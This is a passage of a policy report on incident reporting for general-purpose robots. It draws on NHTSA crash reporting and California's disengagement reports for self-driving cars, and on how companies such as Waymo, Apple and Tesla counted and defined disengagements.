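# Incident and intervention reporting for general-purpose robots: lessons from self-driving cars

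## Why regulators collect reports on robots, and the terms they use

Incident reporting means telling a public authority when a product has injured someone, damaged something or come close to doing so. Airlines, drug companies and makers of medical devices have done it for decades. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, began collecting crash reports from companies with self-driving cars in 2021, under its Standing General Order. Until 2026, California also required companies to report how often their test vehicles left autonomous mode.

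No American reporting scheme is designed specifically for general-purpose robots, which companies sell to do many physical jobs in places built for people. These robots usually have arms and control software that has learned from data. Older rules for medical devices, workplaces and consumer products cover some of their accidents. How to design a dedicated scheme depends first on what the reports are for.

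### Four uses of a report

NHTSA wants crash reports mainly for early warning. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes their purpose as timely notice of incidents that may point to safety defects. Staff look for patterns, follow up with the company, and can take action on the vehicles if they find a defect. Car makers already filed some death and injury reports before 2021. But according to NHTSA's 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, those reports arrived once a quarter, did not show whether the car had any automation, and covered a death only if somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect.

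Insurers, buyers and city councils want to know whose machines do less harm, but a list of crashes is not enough to compare makers. Suppose maker A reports 40 crashes in a year and maker B reports 10. Eight of A's reports describe a car that hit a trailer parked at an angle. A's cars probably have trouble with trailers, however far they drove, and an investigator can start work on that right away. But the crash counts alone don't show which maker's cars are more dangerous. If A's cars drove 20 million miles and B's drove 2 million, B's cars crashed two and a half times as often per mile. And if B's cars cannot send data back to the company, B may not know about half of its crashes.

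When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that nobody could use the figures to compare one manufacturer's safety with another's, because the companies did not report their fleet sizes or mileages. In 2026 NHTSA still does not ask for either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has asked the agency to require standardized reports of miles travelled.

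Regulators also use reports to decide who gets a permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, needs evidence to decide which companies may test driverless cars on the state's roads. But if a company can lose its permit because of a report, it has a reason to read every definition narrowly. Aviation partly addresses this problem by having one agency collect reports to learn from mistakes and another punish them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator.

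Public accountability, by contrast, is a reason to publish the reports. People who share a street or a building with robots never agreed to take part in testing them, and published reports let them check the companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues also give a practical reason: citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms, especially where government is short of staff.

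One scheme can serve all four uses, but only if its designers plan for them before writing the form. Bommasani and colleagues list what any scheme has to settle: which events count, what information to give about each, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. They also cite evidence that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory. Missing reports weaken early warning only moderately, since a real defect will usually turn up again, but they can ruin a comparison between makers if one misses more events than another.

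### The vocabulary

Some of the terms below come from law or engineering standards, and others have only working definitions. SAE, the standards body in the table, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Several car terms have no official counterpart for robots, so the last column gives the nearest match.

| Term | Meaning | Car example | Robot example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
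| Incident | An event in which a robot or vehicle causes, or has a part in, injury, damage or another listed harm | A robotaxi scrapes a parked van | A mobile robot rolls over a warehouse worker's foot |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A car stops a hand's breadth from a cyclist | A humanoid drops a hot pan and a child steps clear |
| Intervention | Any human action that corrects, replaces, stops or rescues a machine working autonomously, on site or remotely | A safety driver grabs the wheel | A worker pulls a jammed box out of a gripper |
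| Disengagement | California's legal term for leaving autonomous mode because of a technology failure or a safety need; one kind of intervention | The software loses track of the lane and the test driver takes over | An arm faults in mid-task and a person finishes the job |
| Exposure | The miles, hours or tasks over which events could have happened; the denominator of a rate | Two million miles of driving | 3,000 hours of work, or 50,000 towels |
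| Operational design domain | The conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, that a system's designers meant it to handle | Mapped city streets, but not in snow | A picking area that people do not enter |
| Automated driving system (ADS) | A system that does the whole driving task within set conditions (SAE Levels 3 to 5) | A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel | A robot that clears a table with nobody supervising |
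| Level 2 driver assistance | A system that steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise | A private car that keeps its lane while the driver watches the road | A robot that folds laundry while someone beside it has to watch and be ready to stop it |
| Remote assistance | Advice or new goals from a distance, while the machine keeps control of its movement | A worker in a control room tells a stopped robotaxi to pass a truck on the left | A remote worker clicks on the box that the robot should pick next |
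| Teleoperation | Direct control of a machine's movement by a person at a distance; for vehicles, remote driving | A remote driver steers a stranded car to the kerb | An operator in a headset moves the robot's arms to open a washing machine |

A single event can fit several rows. If a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian the software had not detected, that is an intervention and a near miss, and California would also have called it a disengagement. Adding the three counts together would count that event three times.

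The line between Level 2 and an ADS depends on whether a person must supervise throughout. Robots have no such official levels, but *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), proposes categories for use in legislation. It excludes motor vehicles from its definition of a robot and divides control into layers. Action planning turns "load the dishwasher" into a series of pick-ups. Motion planning turns each pick-up into joint movements, and motion control carries them out. A low-autonomy system plans its own motions but chooses among action sequences that people wrote in advance. A high-autonomy system also plans the actions. If a person elsewhere directs the motions in real time, FAI classes the system as teleoperated, even when software handles fine joint control.

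Those layers help distinguish teleoperation from remote assistance, which is probably the hardest distinction in the table. A distant person who decides how the arm moves is teleoperating the robot, while one who only decides which cup comes next, and leaves the reach and grip to the robot, is providing remote assistance.

### What general-purpose robots can do, and where

Most robots at work in 2026 are not general-purpose. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the evidence up to early March 2026 and found that the large majority of industrial robots still follow scripts or a remote operator. It put Amazon's fleet at more than a million robots, most of them with limited autonomy. The best machines have probably improved since March, so the figures that follow are a better guide to the general pattern than to the best current performance.

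Warehouses are furthest ahead, with specialized machines. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods at close to human speed in an area without people, and calls for a human when it can't handle an item. Roboticists whom Epoch AI interviewed put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%, possibly at 99.9%. An arm that attempts 5,000 picks in a day fails 50 times at 99% and five times at 99.9%, and many of those failures will need a person. Humanoids were less reliable. The American company Figure released an uncut, hour-long video of one sorting packages at a claimed 95% accuracy and roughly a quarter of a worker's speed, but Epoch AI knew of no real deployment of that skill.

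The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots in factories to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. DYNA Robotics reported that its robots in commercial laundries folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, with 99% of the work passing a quality check. That still leaves about 2,000 bad towels, none of which a safety regulator needs to hear about. If a reporting scheme treated every failed task as an event, it would receive too many such reports to handle.

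Homes are harder for robots because no two are alike and each one keeps changing. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers were already a $10 billion market, but each does only one job. More general robots from Physical Intelligence, a California company, succeeded 95% of the time at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time at folding harder items such as jeans. One of the company's models also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen before. 1X offered its humanoid robot Neo for $20,000, or $500 a month, but when it showed Neo watering plants, the robot did not appear to Epoch AI to be working autonomously.

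Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, before anyone can import or sell them in the country. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) stopped authorizing new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", including humanoids and four-legged robots, unless the Department of War approves an exception. The stated reasons are supply chains and cybersecurity, including the fear that someone could spy through the robots or take them over remotely. They do not include ordinary malfunctions or injuries. Existing models can still be sold and used, and according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, until at least January 2029 they can also receive software updates that protect consumers.

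The limits cover a large share of world production. China has shipped 80% to 90% of all humanoids so far, according to *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), although one analyst quoted in the article said that most Chinese humanoid makers had not yet entered the American market. By 30 October, 13 manufacturers had received exemptions, mostly in industrial and logistics robotics, according to a count cited in *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026).

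A safety reporting rule that used the FCC's definition would cover robot vacuums but could miss a strong robot arm bolted to a factory floor. The definition covers ground-moving machines over 4.4 pounds that sense their surroundings, have a network connection and work at a distance from their operator. Schenck (2026), in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners*, reported the agency's clarification that this includes robot vacuums. Fenwick points out that the definition leaves out certain fixed industrial robots.

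### How robots differ from cars

A car crash leaves evidence that does not depend on the manufacturer. The cars have licence plates, the police often write a report, an insurer photographs the damage, and bystanders on the public road can film what happens. When a robot drops a box on someone's foot in a warehouse or a kitchen, there is no licence plate, the police usually don't attend, and the only witnesses may be the employer or the family.

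Even with those traces, car makers miss crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* says that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted the company after a month. NHTSA acknowledges that the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may not hear of a crash unless the owner calls. The maker of a household robot is in much the same position, although it could learn a good deal from a robot with a permanent network connection if it chose to look.

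A car's odometer also records its exposure, the distance it has driven. A robot that folds towels for eight hours covers no distance. Its maker could count hours switched on, hours in motion or towels folded, and each choice would give a different incident rate.

General-purpose robots also do more kinds of jobs than cars, so they can cause more kinds of harm. NHTSA could build its order for cars around one kind of event, the crash, and a short list of outcomes such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag. A robot that cooks, cleans and carries laundry can burn someone, flood a floor or leave a toy on the stairs. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and widening it as reports come in. That seems right for robots too, but which harms to start with will be less obvious than it was for cars.

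Finally, the person helping the robot is often somewhere else. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and told Epoch AI that many unusual situations had needed teleoperation. NHTSA's order applies if the automation was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. That works fairly well for a car, which changes modes a few times in a trip. A robot might switch between its own software and a remote operator several times while emptying one dishwasher, so both could have controlled it within the same 30 seconds. If it drops a glass on someone's foot, the report has to record whether the software or the operator was moving the arm, and probably only the operator's employer will know.

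## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2025

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required more than crash reports from companies with a testing permit. Each company also had to list its test cars' disengagements once a year, along with the miles the cars had driven. A disengagement is an occasion when the software hands back control or a person takes it, usually without a crash. For most of that time, nobody outside the companies had a better record of the technology's progress. The DMV ended the requirement in April 2026, and the last annual reports run to 30 November 2025.

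### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defines a disengagement as a test car leaving autonomous mode either because of a detected failure of the technology or because "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with no driver, the second condition is that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires switching the system off.

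Braking because the car is rolling towards a cyclist therefore legally counts as a disengagement, but taking the wheel to park at the depot does not. Most of the problems came from cases in between, where the driver took over because they felt uneasy and nobody knows what the car would have done next.

Companies filed reports by 1 January for the twelve months to 30 November. For each disengagement they gave the type of road, a plain-language account of the circumstances, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode. They also listed every car's autonomous miles by month. That gave the public a measure of exposure, which NHTSA's crash data still lack.

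The reports excluded a good deal of driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists exemptions for private roads, other states, simulation, and any system below SAE Level 3, including all Level 2 driver assistance. Cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needed before it could charge passengers, were also exempt.

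The deployment exemption mattered more every year. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In the final reporting year, all permit holders together logged just over 9 million test miles. AB 3061, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, included the complaint that the state stopped collecting such data once a company moved from testing to full deployment.

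Even within testing, disengagements were becoming a less useful measure. According to the California State Assembly, 4.192 million of those last 9 million miles, nearly half, were driverless. The most common kind of disengagement requires someone at the wheel, so it could not happen on those miles.

The California DMV says it intends the reports to give insight into each permit holder's operations, not to compare companies. People made comparisons anyway, and one blogger's post on the 2016 figures, *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, called Google's lead extreme.

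### What researchers learned from the reports

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues collected the first 26 months of reports, to November 2016. The reports covered 12 manufacturers, whose 144 cars drove 1,116,605 autonomous miles and disengaged 5,328 times. Each company used its own format and many of the files were scans, so the researchers extracted the text with text-recognition software and sorted the causes of disengagement using a dictionary of phrases they built from the reports.

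The table gives their counts from December 2015 to November 2016 for companies with more than a handful of disengagements. The last column divides one by the other.

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 635,868 | 123 | 0.2 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 29 | 7 |
| GM Cruise | 9,730 | 149 | 15 |
| Delphi | 3,090 | 167 | 54 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 331 |
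| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 499 |
| Bosch | 983 | 1,442 | 1,467 |

Bosch's disengagement rate is about 7,500 times Waymo's. Waymo's cars were probably much better, but a gap that large reflects differences in what the companies recorded at least as much. Bosch and GM Cruise labelled all their disengagements planned tests. In the reports that Banerjee and colleagues sorted by who ended autonomous mode, Volkswagen attributed all of its disengagements to the car, while Waymo attributed about half to the car and half to the driver.

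Published counts and rates also disagree. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* takes its title from the total number of disengagements for 2016, but the counts that Banerjee and colleagues give for the same reporting year add up to 2,432. For the first reporting period, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, give average rates of 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Google and 980 for Mercedes-Benz. Dividing each company's total disengagements by its total miles gives 0.8 and roughly 590. They most likely averaged monthly rates, so a bad month with few miles counted as much as a good month with many.

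#### Causes

Banerjee and colleagues traced 64% of disengagements to machine learning, with about 44% due to perception errors, such as a missed traffic light or lane marking, and 20% due to planning and control. Ordinary hardware and software faults made up most of the rest. The breakdown excludes Tesla because 98% of its entries were too vague to classify.

Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, started from a much larger set of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in 3,669,472 miles, up to November 2018. But about 147,000 of the disengagements came from two testers who described every driver takeover only as "operator takeover". Boggs and colleagues excluded those, along with planned tests, events in car parks and a few other groups, and analysed the remaining 5,731. Drivers initiated 75% of them. Planning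 problems accounted for 35%, hardware and software for 26% and perception for 21%.

These details of the study come from *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a review by US Department of Transportation researchers Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) that also analyses the 2022 and 2023 reports. There were 8,216 disengagements in the 2022 reports and 6,562 in the 2023 reports, and drivers initiated 86% of them on average. The most common cause over the two years was prediction, meaning a wrong guess about what another road user would do, at 24%, followed by planning at 21%.

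Those percentages largely reflect Apple's problems, because Apple alone filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 ones. Between the two years, the share of planning problems fell from 30% to 9%, and the share of hardware and software problems rose from 11% to 24%. Khan and colleagues attribute such swings to several factors, including companies joining and leaving, new software, and changes in how companies described events. They also found that only 4% of the reports had a distinct description, while the rest repeated stock phrases.

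The DMV never supplied a list of causes to choose from, so every research team invented its own. For example, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) trained a language model to extract causes and effects from the 2014–2020 reports and released the results as a single database (*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*). The work is useful, but much of it would have been unnecessary if the DMV's form had included a drop-down menu of causes.

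Khan and colleagues cite an earlier study that distinguishes faults from insufficiencies, a distinction that seems to deserve more attention than the rankings. In more than 2,500 reports from 2021, the earlier researchers attributed 14% of disengagements to faults, where something had broken or crashed. They attributed 69% to insufficiencies, where every part worked as it was built to but the car still missed an object or planned a bad path.

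#### Trends

Disengagement rates fell as companies drove more. Banerjee and colleagues found a correlation of −0.87 between the logarithms of a car's disengagements per mile and cumulative miles. Favarò, Eurich and Nader calculated trends and average mileages before failure in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (2018), and concluded that the regulations had several shortcomings. By 2019 the lowest rate of any manufacturer was 76 disengagements per million miles, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

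Better software probably explains much of the fall in the disengagement rate, but *Safety Case Templates* points out that the rate can also fall because test drivers come to trust the car, or because the company changes the threshold at which the software hands over control. DEKRA, a German vehicle-testing company, summarises research on the 2014–2019 reports which found that handovers by the car declined with experience while takeovers by drivers rose slightly. Thomas Wagner, whom DEKRA quotes, suggests that either confidence in the technology had stalled or drivers had learned its limits. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the reports can't be used to tell which is right.

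#### Reaction times

For a few years, companies also had to report how long the driver took to take over after the car signaled a failure. Dixit and colleagues found a mean of 0.83 seconds for Google and 0.84 for Mercedes-Benz, close to the 0.82 seconds an older study measured for braking in test cars. Banerjee and colleagues got 0.85 seconds with another year of data, which included a Volkswagen entry of nearly four hours that they believed was an error.

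Reaction times were measured from the alert, so they left out the time a driver needs to notice a problem when the car gives no warning, as was the case in most driver takeovers. The drivers were also trained and paid to watch. Dixit and colleagues reported that reactions slowed as miles accumulated, and interpreted this as growing trust. The correlations were 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that reaction times were available only in the 2015–2017 reports, so nobody could use later reports to study the question further.

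#### Links to crashes

The evidence that disengagements are a good warning of crashes is weak. If they were, that alone would make them worth collecting. Banerjee and colleagues describe 42 of the 5,328 disengagements as having led to accidents, or one in 127. But in the list of 12 crashes that Dixit and colleagues compiled up to February 2016, the driver had taken over moments before the crash in only three, and in seven the test car was standing still when another vehicle hit it. IEEE Spectrum found that none of the 2016 disengagements resulted in an accident.

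The number of disengagements per crash also varied widely between companies. Waymo reported 18 and Delphi 572, although Delphi had just one crash. Banerjee and colleagues took this as a sign that the companies judged the severity of disengagements differently.

Crashes did increase with miles driven. Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between a company's monthly miles and its monthly crashes. For Google alone it was 0.49, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also reported a correlation of 0.98 between running totals of miles and crashes, but running totals never fall, so they will correlate strongly almost whatever happens. Miles are a sensible measure of exposure for cars, but the 0.98 figure adds little evidence for using them.

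### How Google, Apple and Tesla counted

#### Google and Waymo

Google's first report listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles. In 272 of them, the car had detected a failure and handed control to the driver. The other 69 were driver takeovers. According to Dixit and colleagues, Google chose these by simulating what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. The simulated car hit something in 13 cases and did something else unsafe in the other 56, such as misreading a traffic light or failing to yield to a pedestrian.

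A year later, Waymo (2016) described the procedure to the DMV in more detail. When a driver takes over, the car saves the circumstances. Engineers then replay the event in a simulator to predict how the car and everyone around it would have moved without the takeover. They can repeat the simulation thousands of times with different timing, speeds and angles, and they use the results to decide which takeovers mattered for safety. Waymo wrote that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and it reported 124 of these events.

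Waymo had a decent argument for this reading of the rule. The regulation covers takeovers that safe operation "requires", and Waymo quoted the DMV's explanation that the definition was meant to exclude common or routine disengagements. The dispute is over who should judge what safety required, the driver with half a second to decide or an engineer using a simulator afterwards. The simulator uses more information about the car than the driver has, but its prediction of what a startled pedestrian would have done is a guess, and the company whose record is at stake wrote the software.

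Suppose a company's test drivers take over 200 times in 100,000 miles, or 2 times per 1,000 miles. If the company's filter keeps only 20 of those takeovers, it reports a rate of 0.2. A rival whose drivers took over 50 times in the same distance, and which reports every takeover, publishes a rate of 0.5. The rival's published rate is two and a half times as high, even though it had a quarter as many takeovers.

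Waymo's own trend does not depend much on the filter. Its reported disengagement rate fell by 75% in one year, from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. Nearly all of the drop came from failures that the car detected itself, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Driver takeovers that passed through the simulator fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. But Waymo also set the thresholds at which the car registered a failure, such as after an odd reading from a position sensor, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from fewer odd readings.

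#### Apple

In July 2018 Apple, which had been counting nearly all disengagements of its self-driving test cars, began disclosing only what it called "Important Disengagements". According to a letter to the DMV that AppleInsider reported on, the cars drove 24,604 miles from April 2017 to June 2018, with 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 software disengagements, or about three per mile combined. Under the new definition, Apple reported 28 disengagements in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

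Apple's reported disengagement rate fell by a factor of about 6,000 over a summer. Apple described its earlier counts as over-inclusive, so the drop is not good evidence of progress. Some of it may reflect real improvement, but there is no way to tell from the letter.

The press mostly used a third figure. 9to5Mac gave Apple 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1.1 miles, and compared it with Waymo's one every 11,154. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) mentioned the new threshold, and contrasted one important disengagement every 2,005 miles with one every 1.1 miles "if the full data is counted". But there were no full data for the second half of the year. The 1.1-mile figure combines months in which Apple counted every disengagement with months in which it counted almost none, so it doesn't represent the rate in either period.

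The later reports don't fit either definition well. Apple's cars drove 7,544 miles with 64 disengagements in 2019, or one every 118 miles, and 18,805 miles with 130 disengagements in 2020, or one every 145 miles. Fortune (2021) took this as a sign of improvement, but both years look much worse than late 2018, when the rate was one every 2,005 miles. Apple may have changed its threshold again, its routes, or both.

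#### Tesla

Tesla hardly appears in the reports. For the first period it told the DMV that it had no disengagements, and supplied no other data. For the second it reported the 182 disengagements in 550 miles shown in the table. These came from a few prototypes which, according to Electrek's sources, were mainly filming demonstration videos. In a letter that Electrek quoted, Tesla then said that in 2017 it had tested no vehicles on California's public roads "in autonomous mode, as defined by California law". It said much the same for 2018. By early 2026 its total since 2016 was 562 test miles, with none since 2019, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*.

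During those years Tesla sold cars with driver-assistance software and marketed one package as Full Self-Driving. Tesla maintained that this software was Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a November 2020 letter in which Tesla told the DMV that the test version could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or road debris, among other things. In a December follow-up, Tesla repeated that the feature did not make the cars autonomous.

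Tesla's reading of the state's rules was probably correct, but the result was odd. California got a report if a Waymo test driver grabbed the wheel because the car was about to run a red light, but not if a Tesla customer with no special training did the same. Crashes were different, since the federal order also covers Level 2 cars.

### Gaming, and the opportunity for it

Almost all the documented "gaming" of these reports involves how companies defined disengagements. Apple changed its threshold in the middle of a reporting year, Waymo ran takeovers through its own simulator, and Bosch and GM Cruise reported all their disengagements as planned tests. Apple and Waymo explained their methods in documents they sent to the DMV, so "gaming" may be too strong a word, and their motives are unknown. A company's label could also affect which disengagements researchers analyzed. Boggs and colleagues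 excluded those that companies had recorded as planned tests. Banerjee and colleagues kept the ones from Bosch and GM Cruise, reasoning that the tests were planned but the disengagements had occurred naturally.

Companies reported total miles for each car without splitting them by road type, so a fleet could lower its disengagement rate by moving from city streets to motorways, and nobody could correct for the change. According to Khan and colleagues, the share of disengagements that happened on streets fell from about 60% in 2022 to 24% in 2023. Neither they nor Banerjee and colleagues, who warn that not all miles are equivalent, offer evidence that any company chose its roads with the report in mind.

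The reports did not cover testing in other states, which was lawful and common. Waymo (2019) wrote that its cars drove six million miles in 2018, 1.2 million of them in California. A company could in principle test its least reliable software elsewhere and bring it to California once it worked. It could also have ordinary reasons to test in several states, and readers can't tell from the mileage alone which reasons applied.

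The most dangerous way for a company to improve its published rate would be to discourage test drivers from taking over. None of these studies documents a company doing so. Waymo told the DMV that it directed its drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary, and Khan and colleagues describe safety drivers who were instructed to disengage if they had any doubt. Still, companies have an incentive to discourage takeovers wherever every takeover counts against them. Waymo's filter helped here because drivers could take over out of unease without worsening the published rate, but outsiders had to trust the filter.

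Nobody knows how many disengagements went unreported. Banerjee and colleagues declined to estimate the number, noting that companies could interpret "safe" operation and technology "failure" differently and that enforcement was difficult.

### Arguments over the metric

In a post about the pace of its testing, Waymo (2017) offered that year's disengagement report as one indication of progress. Two years later it still announced a falling rate, but called for "a wider array of data points beyond disengagements alone". Waymo had already made a more substantial objection in the 2016 report, where it wrote that the aim of testing is to collect as much data as possible while operating safely, not to minimise disengagements. A company that tests its cars at difficult junctions learns faster but reports a higher rate of disengagements.

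Khan and colleagues cite *The Disengagement Myth*, a post by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for the reasons a car may leave autonomous mode: an urgent situation on the road, the driver's caution or preference, courtesy to other road users, or a limitation or error in the system. Only the last is plainly a weakness of the software, and a simple count does not separate them. Apple had criticized the reports in 2017, before its own figures drew attention. According to 9to5Mac, it wrote that the public needed transparent and intuitive safety data, which disengagement reports did not provide.

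The California DMV came to share the industry's view. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the agency said that disengagement reporting gave no meaningful safety insights, and that the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. This description of the old rule does not match the legal text, which covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. It is also close to the opposite of what the DMV had said when it adopted the definition. Companies could hardly be expected to interpret the rule consistently if the agency itself had not.

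Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, argued for the reports while the state was preparing to allow cars without test drivers. It called crash and disengagement reports a public "window into the state of self-driving technology" in a statement carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, and wanted such disclosure to continue after deployment. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, it also used the figures to argue that the cars still needed human drivers. The figures were hard to use this way because a high count could mean bad software or a cautious driver, and a low count could mean that a company had strictly filtered which disengagements it reported.

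The first argument holds up better. The reports were regular and public, included the miles driven, and covered problems that did not end in a crash. Most of their defects came from the reporting form and the definition of a disengagement, which the DMV could have changed. Khan and colleagues offer their list of causes as a template for consistent reporting, and suggest standard descriptions of the driving scenario, road, weather and traffic. The DMV could also have asked for the unfiltered number of takeovers alongside the filtered one. That would have settled much of the argument about Google and Apple with little extra work, since both companies already had the records.

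The DMV replaced the disengagement reports with other measures, including hard braking and stranded driverless cars. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure, which the DMV describes as a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. The number of takeovers reported will depend largely on how companies interpret "malfunction". In the 2021 reports, something had broken in about one disengagement in seven. If a car with every part in working order fails to notice a pedestrian and the test driver brakes in time, a company could argue that the takeover did not respond to a system failure.

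## Federal crash reports under the Standing General Order

NHTSA's Standing General Order leaves companies less room for that kind of argument, because the duty to report starts with an impact, which other people can often see or photograph. NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. The order applies only to the car makers, software developers and fleet operators that NHTSA has named (106 of them in 2026), so private owners don't have to report.

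### Which crashes count

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any property damage, injury or death. An automated car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, when a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi is involved if someone alleges that its braking contributed to the crash.

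A company's duty to report a crash begins when it has "notice" of the crash, which means information from any source and in any form, including sensor data, a customer's phone call, a lawsuit or a news story. The company can't wait to confirm the facts before reporting. A company that hears of a crash only through another company's report doesn't have to file its own unless it knows something materially different.

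The automation must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on counts. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency's reply to public comments on the order, says the 30-second window allows for handovers and for confusion about who is driving. Without the window, a crash would not have to be reported if the software gave control back one second before impact.

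The deadline depends on how severe the crash was. A company has five calendar days after receiving notice of the crash if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, if an air bag inflated in any of the vehicles, or if a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user". That term covers pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and anyone else who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs a tow truck after the crash.

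Companies must report less severe ADS crashes by the 15th of the following month. A crash qualifies if the company expects the damage to exceed $1,000. A crash with lower expected damage also qualifies if the ADS vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or if no other vehicle was involved. Companies don't have to file monthly reports for Level 2 cars.

The table applies these rules to four crashes in which the automation was engaged, no one needed to go to a hospital, and no vehicle needed towing.

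| Crash | Report due | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another car bumps a parked robotaxi and does $800 of damage | None | The damage is below $1,000 and the robotaxi did not hit anything |
| A robotaxi hits a post and does $300 of damage | Monthly | No other vehicle was involved, so the $1,000 threshold doesn't matter |
| A robotaxi touches a pedestrian, who is unhurt | Five days if anything was damaged or anyone alleges an injury; otherwise arguably none | Striking a pedestrian triggers the five-day deadline, but only if the impact was a "crash" |
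| A Level 2 car hits a parked car and no air bag inflates | None | Property damage alone never triggers a Level 2 report |

It is unclear whether a company must report a vehicle that touches a pedestrian without causing harm. The five-day list includes any strike of a pedestrian, with no mention of injury. But the list applies only to crashes, and a crash requires damage, injury or an allegation of either, though something as minor as a cracked phone would be enough. A cautious company would probably report the touch anyway, since the pedestrian may complain of a sore knee the next morning, but a company that didn't would have a decent legal argument.

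A Level 2 crash can be exempt from reporting even if the repair costs $15,000. NHTSA justifies this lighter duty on the grounds that an ADS does all of the driving, with no driver involved. That is a fair reason to ask more of robotaxis, but it leaves the reports with very little about ordinary Level 2 collisions, which could show where the software tends to go wrong before someone gets hurt.

#### How the rules loosened

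At first, companies had one day to report any crash, including those involving Level 2 systems, that led to a death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment or a tow-away, or that involved a vulnerable road user. They then had to file an update within ten days. Every other ADS crash went into a monthly report, however small the damage. An amendment in August 2021 did not change these requirements in substance, according to NHTSA (2021). The next amendment, in force from May 2023, gave companies five days to report crashes with a tow-away or air bag deployment in which nobody was badly hurt, and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

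The 2025 version removed the one-day deadline. NHTSA sensibly reasoned that the deadline made companies keep staff on call at weekends, even though the agency often did not begin its own follow-up for several days. The new version also ended duplicate reports of the same crash, which had added little and sometimes caused confusion, and it no longer requires a report just because a Level 2 car was towed after a crash.

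The amendment also ended the monthly "nothing to report" filing, which may be a greater loss than it seems. In that filing, a company stated that it knew of no crashes, and NHTSA could penalise it if the statement was false. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may not have looked for any.

These changes also make trends hard to read, because a fall in reports after June 2025 could come entirely from the new thresholds.

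#### How many reports, and at what cost

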